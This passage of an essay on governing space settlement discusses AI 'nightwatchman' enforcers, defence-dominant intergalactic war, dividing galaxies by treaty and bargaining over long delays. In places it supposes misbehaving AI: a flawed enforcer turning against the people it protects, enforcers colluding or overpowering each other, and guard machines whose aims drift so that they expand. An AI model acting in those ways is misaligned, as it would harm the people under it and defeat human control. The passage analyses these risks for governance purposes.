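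A nightwatchman's failure is also less dangerous when the threat is expansion rather than vacuum decay, because an expander needs unclaimed territory. If a nightwatchman fails deep inside the settled region, the rogue colony's neighbours already own every nearby star and have nightwatchmen of their own. Failures matter most at the frontier, where the galaxies ahead are still empty, and only until settlers have filled those galaxies. This assumes that a settled system can hold out against a rogue neighbour.

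### One design or many

If all the nightwatchmen were identical, a single bug could turn every one of them against the people they were protecting. A flawed nightwatchman would also be an exceptionally dangerous expander, since it already has decisive power in its system and controls the launchers. Forethought considers using very different designs that enforce the same code, but points out that more designs mean a greater chance that at least one has a flaw. If each design has an independent 1% chance of a fatal flaw and is in charge of some of the settlements, every added design raises the chance that some settlements have a flawed nightwatchman.

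| Number of designs | Chance that at least one has a flaw | Chance that all of them do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 3% | 1 in a million |
| 10 | 10% | 1 in 100 billion billion |
| 100 | 63% | effectively nil |

Guarding against vacuum decay depends on keeping the middle column low, so a single design is best. Several designs look better against expanders, because settlements with working nightwatchmen could contain those whose nightwatchmen had failed.

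The trade-off is less severe if every settlement gets all the designs. If each probe carries three nightwatchmen, and at least two must agree before any action is taken, the system fails only if at least two of the designs have flaws. The chance of that is about 0.03%, compared with 1% for a single design. Neyman suggests a related arrangement for the Earth, in which one AI decides how to keep the peace, a second checks that the decision is within the rules, and a third carries it out. In both cases the machines must be unable to overpower one another or strike a deal. The 0.03% figure also assumes that the designers didn't all make the same mistake, which is doubtful if they trained at the same institutions or used the same AI systems.

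### Launches before the scheme, and strangers outside it

A probe that leaves before the scheme exists will carry no enforcer, and one travelling near the speed of light would be hard to catch. So somebody must control every launcher in the solar system before the first capable probe is ready. *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?* (Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse, 2026) estimates the cost of trying this by force. Orbital interceptors that destroy rockets as they leave today's launch sites might cost $150–390 billion to set up, and $0.6–1.6 trillion over 20 years. The United States is already pursuing a missile defence system of similar capability. Gentler methods, such as occupying the best orbits and the best sites on the Moon, would raise a rival's costs for a comparable presence in space by only about 5–7%.

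So at least one country could afford to attempt it, although interceptors over the Earth would do little about factories already established on the Moon or among the asteroids. A country able to enforce the nightwatchman rule on everyone else could also exempt itself. Forethought expects people to see the need for such a rule before any self-replicating probes leave, but says this isn't guaranteed.

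The scheme doesn't cover aliens. Stone observes that an enforcer would have to either dominate civilisations it shares no history with or negotiate with them across large differences in values, biology and technology. The nightwatchmen could organise a defence, but the rules against racing might leave them little territory to defend. Suppose those rules hold ships to 90% of light speed, and aliens set out at the same moment from a billion light years away at nearly the speed of light. The settlers would get there first in only about 2% of the reachable universe. Rough estimates suggest that the last few percent of speed takes only a small share of a star's energy. Allowing such speeds would narrow the gap, but it would also mean that the rules didn't prevent much racing.

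A new species could also evolve on a planet inside the settled region. Nightwatchmen stationed in that system would notice it, but Forethought's plan puts them only where probes have gone. Somebody would have to decide in advance whether the code binds a species that had no part in writing it, and whether to install a nightwatchman over that species.

### A mistake in the code

Forethought counts lock-in among the main drawbacks of its own proposal, because a code that forbids too much and is hard to change could block moral and social progress. But a code that is too permissive would leave loopholes, and one that is easy to change would tempt rogue actors to change it. Such tampering is particularly dangerous with expanders, since a single forged update could unlock the launchers in every settlement it reached.

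Distance makes legitimate revision harder still. In a fast expansion, most settlements could never get a reply from home, so a vote that includes everyone would be impossible. Forethought acknowledges that distant settlements will stop hearing from the centre but doesn't expect many scientific updates, because researchers in the solar system should already know which disasters are physically possible. But moral mistakes may take much longer to find, and by then most of the nightwatchmen would be out of reach.

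The prohibition on unlicensed launches is fairly easy to define, but commenters on *AI 2040* had more trouble with the scenario's rules against slavery and torture. One called such rules neither sufficient nor well defined, and another thought a rule against brainwashing would be harder to write. A third asked what would stop believers from telling their AI assistants to keep them faithful to a religion forever, and expected the practice to spread as people competed to show loyalty. A nightwatchman would have to either intervene, and so judge what people may believe, or protect a settlement in which nobody could ever change their mind.

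Forethought would have people decide on a final code only after careful reflection. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) questions proposals like this, arguing that a "long reflection", in which humanity works out its values before committing itself, sounds liberal but risks becoming illiberal in practice. This objection is relevant to the nightwatchman because somebody has to hold back those who want to leave while the others reflect. The paper also argues that markets and democracy would still work in the far future, partly because democratic institutions can go on correcting errors. But elections in one galaxy can't correct an expander in another unless the voters have some means of enforcement there, and the nightwatchman is one of the few proposals that provide it.

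### When Forethought would oppose it, and when the machines would switch off

Forethought says that we should trust no present government with this power, since a system built to find terrorists can also find dissidents. It expects that people will eventually be able to build provably secure AI systems with precisely specified tasks, though nobody has done so yet. If it proves impossible to guarantee that a nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code, Forethought would probably oppose the scheme. Even with such a guarantee, some people would find constant surveillance incompatible with freedom or privacy.

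To limit that loss, Forethought suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once settlers have reached every available star system and, ideally, the galaxies have drifted out of contact. A disaster in one galaxy could then no longer spread to the others. Forethought thinks the vast majority of lives might come after that point, in which case only a small fraction of people would ever live under surveillance. It admits that switching off would leave nobody to prevent a cruel civilisation from creating suffering in its own galaxy.

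The wait for the Local Group to become isolated would last 150 billion years, roughly eleven times the present age of the universe. A commenter on Stone's earlier essay also noted that cosmic expansion gives protection only on very long timescales. Even after isolation, gravity would keep neighbours within the Local Group, or within any single galaxy, in contact. If the nightwatchmen switched off, one star system could start taking over the rest. If a single nightwatchman in a galaxy stayed on while the others shut down, it would have no equal left.

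### Whether this is a singleton

The nightwatchmen come close to Bostrom's definition of a singleton, a single highest decision-making agency that can keep its supremacy and control its domain. No one in any settlement can overthrow them, they decide which ships may claim territory, and they may collect taxes. They also resemble one of his examples, an unobtrusive machine. Bostrom wanted to build obedience to the basic laws into the colonists, whereas Forethought's scheme puts it in a machine that travels with them. Neyman calls the single night watchman for the Earth a singleton outright.

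However, the enforcers are hard to describe as one agency, because nobody makes decisions for all of them. Copies a billion light years apart cannot consult each other, and they may give different answers to a question the code doesn't cover. Once messages from the centre stop arriving, each copy keeps applying the last rules it received. Enforcers with different designs would be even less like a single agency. The inhabitants would also still make most of the decisions that affect their lives.

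Whether the settlements form a singleton probably changes over time. While a common authority can still send updates to every settlement, it can change the law everywhere, which closely fits Bostrom's idea of a singleton. After the galaxies have lost contact, each would have its own supreme authority and could count as a separate singleton. In the long period between, neighbours could still fight over territory but could not quickly agree on a new law. Whether they form a singleton then depends on whether machines with the same aims count as one agency even when they can't confer. Bostrom's broad sense of "singleton" would allow them to count as one.

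Some objections to a singleton are weaker here, because settlements with different ways of life could still learn from one another's example. But the objection that nobody could remove a bad ruler remains. The inhabitants of a settlement could not defeat their nightwatchman, and any neighbours strong enough to help would need permission from a copy of the same machine to send ships.

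## Defence and bargaining: expanders without domination

A settlement strong enough to defend itself would not need a nightwatchman to protect it from its neighbours. The 990 contented civilisations could then let the ten expanders settle some of the galaxies, if the 990 could defend the rest themselves or reach a deal over them. This might keep the ten from dominating, though it would not stop them from expanding.

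### Why defence might win

Defence dominance means that holding territory takes far fewer resources than conquering it. It is the third of Assadi's conditions for keeping competition from deciding the future. For example, while farming spread across the major continents, farmers long had no ships able to reach some remote islands. Assadi suggests that this may be how the Andaman Islanders in the Indian Ocean kept their way of life.

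In *War in space* (2026), the podcaster Rob Wiblin presents the AI researcher Beren Millidge's analysis of a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, which are 2.5 million light years apart. Each side controls the energy of every star in its galaxy and has nothing useful left to invent. The attacker can use lasers, missiles or invasion ships.

A laser gives no warning, because no news can travel faster than the beam. On Wiblin's figures, a galaxy's combined lasers could deliver enough energy to blow the Earth apart in about a thousandth of a second. But the attacker sees each target where it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. If a habitat changes its speed by one metre per second, after five million years it will be roughly 1,000 times the Earth's distance from the Sun away from its predicted position. A cautious defender would therefore take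 its stars apart for fuel and live in billions of mobile habitats that keep changing course at random.

Missiles can steer towards a moving target, but they travel slower than light, so defenders can see them coming. A missile launched from *d* light years away at a fraction *v* of light speed arrives *d*(1/*v* − 1) years after the light from its launch.

| Distance | Warning at 90% of light speed | At 99% | At 99.99% |
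|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 light years (nearest star) | 6 months | 15 days | 4 hours |
| 100 light years | 11 years | 1 year | 4 days |
| 2.5 million light years (Andromeda) | 280,000 years | 25,000 years | 250 years |

These times assume that somebody notices the launch. Wiblin expects decades or centuries of warning even if defenders don't notice a missile until it has entered their galaxy.

Defenders can make a missile miss by pushing it slightly sideways, without having to destroy it. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous critique of Millidge's essay, objects that the push takes more energy than Millidge implies, about 10²⁰ joules for a million-tonne missile. But accelerating that missile to 90% of light speed takes about 10²⁶ joules, a million times as much.

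Invasion ships have to slow down before they can land. Even an ideal rocket braking from 99% of light speed must start braking with about 14 kilograms for every kilogram it lands, and its exhaust points towards the defenders, which could warn them of the attack. A magnetic sail could brake without fuel by dragging against the thin gas between galaxies, but it would give off radiation that defenders could detect. The ships would then face an entire galaxy's industry with their own supplies millions of light years away.

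### Reasons for doubt

The required size of the laser is uncertain. According to the critique, such a narrow beam would need emitters spread over at least 100 billion kilometres. The standard formula for the spreading of light gives only about 100 million kilometres for an infrared beam that hits a spot 300 kilometres in radius. That is less than the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and probably manageable for a civilisation that runs a galaxy. If the critique were right, defenders would be even safer.

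Its objection to the war between equals is more serious. Suppose an attacker has to use five times as many resources as the defender. An attacker with one galaxy would fail against a neighbour willing to use a little over a fifth of its own. An attacker with a thousand galaxies could win, but it would use up about five to take one if the defender fought to the end. Wiblin concludes that a paperclip maximiser would stay at home because conquest would leave it with fewer paperclips.

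A locust might attack anyway. Once no unclaimed galaxies remain, it can keep spreading only by conquest, and it doesn't care what it destroys in the process. If the ten expanders had divided the reachable universe among themselves, each would hold about two billion galaxies. A civilisation defending a single galaxy with a fivefold advantage would still lose to an expander using a small part of its forces. Cosmic expansion would eventually carry separate groups of galaxies out of one another's reach, but Assadi estimates that this is tens of billions of years away.

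Defence is also weaker at short range. Between neighbouring stars, an attacker's information about its target is only about eight years old when the laser beam arrives, so the area it must search is about 350 billion times smaller than in the war with Andromeda. A faction of locusts that arises inside a settled galaxy may therefore threaten its neighbours more than a whole galaxy of locusts next door would. Defence dominance may confine defectors to one galaxy, but it does not remove the problem.

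Defence also depends on preparation. Wiblin notes that a civilisation clustered around predictable stars and planets, as humanity is, would be an easy target. People who only wanted to keep what they had might have to dismantle their suns and leave their planets. They would also have to catch nearly every self-replicating probe, because one that slipped through could build weapons locally. Assadi is unsure whether the most advanced technology will favour defence, and whether people will give up consumption now for benefits so far in the future. A galaxy could lose its defences through slow neglect.

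Defence compares best with the other remedies when the threat is alien newcomers. The inhabitants of a prepared galaxy can resist them without knowing their aims or having made an agreement with them.

### Arriving first

Defence protects what somebody already holds, and unclaimed galaxies have nobody to defend them. In fact, a strong defence makes it more valuable to reach them first. Suppose two groups want the same empty galaxy, and whichever arrives first keeps it with probability *r*. Arriving first instead of second then raises a group's chance of ending up with the galaxy by

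*r* − (1 − *r*) = 2*r* − 1

Arriving first gains nothing if attack and defence are evenly matched, so that *r* is one half, but it is worth 98% of the galaxy if defenders win 99% of the time.

Wiblin therefore expects a "cosmic land grab" lasting a few million years, after which whoever took a galaxy first would probably keep it. That is only long enough to reach the nearest galaxies, since the most distant ones within reach are billions of years away. But a small lead could decide who gets the distant ones. On a journey of ten billion light years, a probe that is faster by three parts in a billion arrives about 30 years before a slower rival, roughly the time Armstrong and Sandberg allow for surrounding a star with collectors. *How to make the future better* warns of a similar land grab within the solar system, where one country or company could seize unowned resources and turn a temporary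 technological lead into permanent superiority.

If each of the 990 held one galaxy and defended it perfectly, they would keep 990 galaxies out of 20 billion. They would be safe, but the ten expanders would still dominate. To prevent that, the 990 would have to settle many more galaxies than they want, perhaps by putting off enjoyment until after the race to expand, as Shulman proposed.

Forethought points out that even if every star system could defend itself, a rogue one could still waste resources on racing, start a disaster that spreads, or create suffering on an enormous scale. If a galaxy's rulers were cruel, its defences would also keep out anyone trying to rescue their victims.

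### Dividing space before anyone settles it

The race would be unnecessary if everyone agreed beforehand who would get which galaxies. An equal division among the thousand civilisations would give each 20 million, so the ten expanders would get 1% of the total instead of nearly all of it. Even if all ten were locusts, they would waste only that 1%, as long as they kept to their borders.

The ten would accept this only if they expected to do worse without a treaty. If they know that the 990 will stay at home whatever happens, they have no reason to sign. The 990 therefore need to be willing to launch probes of their own if the talks fail. The threat is believable because a civilisation with a finished swarm of collectors could launch them within hours.

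*Carving up the future* warns that governments and AI companies may settle the long-term future as hastily, and with as little knowledge, as Spain and Portugal divided the Americas. The two countries negotiated their treaty within 15 months of Columbus's return from his first voyage in March 1493. They had no maps, and Columbus insisted until his death that he had reached Asia. The treaty did little to restrain England, France and the Netherlands, which had not signed it and founded colonies anyway. Nobody had consulted the people who already lived in the Americas. Aliens would likewise not be party to an agreement dividing up space, and a species that evolved inside somebody's allotted territory would have had no say in it.

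80,000 Hours' *Space governance* recommends deciding in advance how to allocate property in space and settle disputes over it, because merely delaying risky moves may require more international agreement than anyone can get. Current law is unclear. Common Wealth's *Star Wars* describes a dispute over whether the 1967 Outer Space Treaty bans all appropriation of space or only appropriation by states. *On owning galaxies* argues that today's property rights probably would not survive the arrival of superintelligence, and attributes the opposite view to a lack of imagination.

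A treaty could divide space in stages, so that people don't have to allocate all of it while they still know little. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* proposes allocating everything within 1,000 light years now and leaving each further 1,000-light-year shell to some future competition or civic process. About half of the reachable volume lies in the outermost fifth of the radius, so most galaxies would stay unallocated for a very long time.

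But if ships are already on their way at 99% of light speed, a ruling sent from home gains on them only slowly. To reach the ships before they entered each new shell, the authorities would have to issue a ruling about every ten years. Alternatively, the authorities could hold the ships back, if everyone obeyed. A commenter on the proposal objected that people could clone themselves to claim more shares. The author suggests counting a person and their clones as one claimant. Expanders would be especially likely to exploit any gap in that rule, because many want more copies of themselves anyway.

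Defence dominance helps to enforce borders once each party has occupied its share, but before then it helps cheats. An expander that sends probes into someone else's empty galaxies may be well entrenched by the time the owner arrives, and the owner would have to mount the kind of invasion that usually fails. The forfeitable deposits that Assadi discusses would be little help. To deter someone who could steal a billion galaxies, a deposit would have to be worth about as much to them as those galaxies, and few parties would own anything so valuable.

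A careful owner would therefore occupy its whole share at once, even if it wanted to leave those galaxies empty. The 990 would have to send guard machines to places they never meant to visit. If those machines changed their aims over billions of years, they would be well placed to expand.

### Letting others settle in return for safeguards

People who dislike what others would do with the galaxies can also bargain with them over it. Tomasik recommends a bargain in which opponents of settlement stop obstructing it, and settlers might agree in return not to spread wild animals to other planets or run simulations or programs that suffer. In the short term, the two sides could redirect donations from opposing campaigns to a project that both support. Tomasik thinks that if the settlers showed no concern for suffering, their critics should stop cooperating until they did.

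Both sides might accept a deal. Suppose obstruction has a 1% chance of preventing settlement and all the suffering it would bring, while a deal has a 50% chance of preventing a tenth of that suffering. On average, the deal prevents 5% of the suffering, five times as much as obstruction. The settlers also gain if the safeguards take up less than 1% of the value they hope to create, because the deal removes a 1% chance of losing all of it.

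The critics must make the deal while they can still obstruct the technology's development. Tomasik expects those who keep developing it to end up with most of the world's power. They could then drop the safeguards without fearing much retaliation, unless they themselves had come to care about suffering.

Tomasik adds that any two factions should be able to gain from trade if each values extra control less the more it already has. Suppose two factions each have a 50% chance of winning a war for all the galaxies, and a faction values a share *s* of them at *s*<sup>*a*</sup>. That faction will accept a guaranteed share instead of fighting if the share is at least 0.5<sup>1/*a*</sup>.

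| How a group values galaxies | *a* | Smallest guaranteed share it would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Sixteen times as many are twice as good | 1/4 | 6% |
| Four times as many are twice as good | 1/2 | 25% |
| Twice as many are twice as good | 1 | 50% |
| Twice as many are four times as good | 2 | 71% |

If both groups value four times as many galaxies only twice as much, they can agree on any division that gives each at least a quarter. If they value twice as many galaxies twice as much, they can agree only on an equal split, and they gain from it only if war would destroy something. If they value twice as many galaxies four times as much, each group wants 71% of the galaxies, so they will fight unless war would destroy a great deal.

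Most people today seem to want additional wealth less as they get richer. When everyone gets richer, neighbours have more to steal, but people are also more satisfied with what they have. Assadi cites research by Ben Garfinkel suggesting that the second effect is strong enough for conflict to lose its appeal. However, Assadi warns that this is a fact about present human psychology and may change.

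*Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* argues that someone who wanted every possible year of life might never have enough resources. People soon tire of bigger mansions, but a thousand galaxies could support about a thousand times as many years of life as one.

### Why a locust has little reason to trade

A paperclip maximiser's desire for resources doesn't diminish either, but others can still trade with it because it is indifferent to most of what they care about. It might agree to run its factories with programs that cannot suffer in exchange for a few extra galaxies. It would gain more metal from the galaxies than it lost to the safeguards, and its neighbours would prevent a lot of suffering while giving up little.

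Locusts are much harder to bargain with because they want only territory and speed, which the others are trying to deny them. A safeguard that slows their probes takes away something they value, and they value comfort and security only as a means of spreading. A guaranteed share of the galaxies is no more attractive to them than a gamble that yields the same share on average.

They might still accept a border while a war would slow them down more than waiting would. But they would have a strong reason to break the agreement once they were strong enough, and their neighbours would know this when signing it. The neighbours would therefore have to stay as heavily armed as they would be without a treaty.

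### Earl, Andy and the two-million-year wait

Even traders with a lot to gain need some assurance that the other side is keeping its part of the deal. In Forethought's bargain, Earl creates hedonium on Earth in return for Andy running copies of Earl in Andromeda. News of any cheating takes about two million years to arrive.

Suppose each gains *b* a year from the other's work and gives up *c* a year to do his own. Each also values a benefit less the longer he has to wait for it, at a rate *δ* per year. If Andy cheats, he saves *c* a year from the start. Earl keeps working until the news arrives *τ* years later, so Andy loses *b* a year only from then on. Even if Earl then stops for good, honesty pays only if

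*b* × *e*<sup>−*δτ*</sup> ≥ *c*

If *b* is twice *c* and the news takes two million years, Andy must value a benefit a million years away at least 71% as much as one today. Someone who discounted the future by 1% a year would cheat at once. *δ* also has to allow for the risk that one side's aims will drift, or that a war or accident will end the trade. Even for someone who doesn't mind waiting, the combined chance of these has to be below about one in three million a year.

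Very patient and stable traders could therefore cope with the delay. A harder problem is that Earl may never find out that Andy cheated, since he probably can't tell from Earth what Andy's computers are running. In that case, Andy gains nothing by being honest. Even if Earl did find out, warning Andy's other trading partners could take still longer, and Andy could keep cheating them in the meantime. A nightwatchman at each end could inspect the computers, but then the bargain would depend on the nightwatchmen.

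Trade with more distant galaxies also has an end date. Andromeda belongs to the Local Group and will stay within reach, but cosmic expansion will eventually cut off partners outside the group. Near the end, neither side can punish cheating before they lose contact. Each side then has a reason to stop cooperating slightly earlier, in case the other does so first. The same reasoning applies at each earlier stage, so cooperation may never start.

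Tomasik's safeguards are just as hard to check from a distance, because a program that suffers may look exactly like one that doesn't. They would also bind only the settlers who agreed to them, so they would do nothing about suffering caused by aliens. The critics' best chance would be to persuade the settlers to build the safeguards into their probes before launch, while inspectors could still examine the code.
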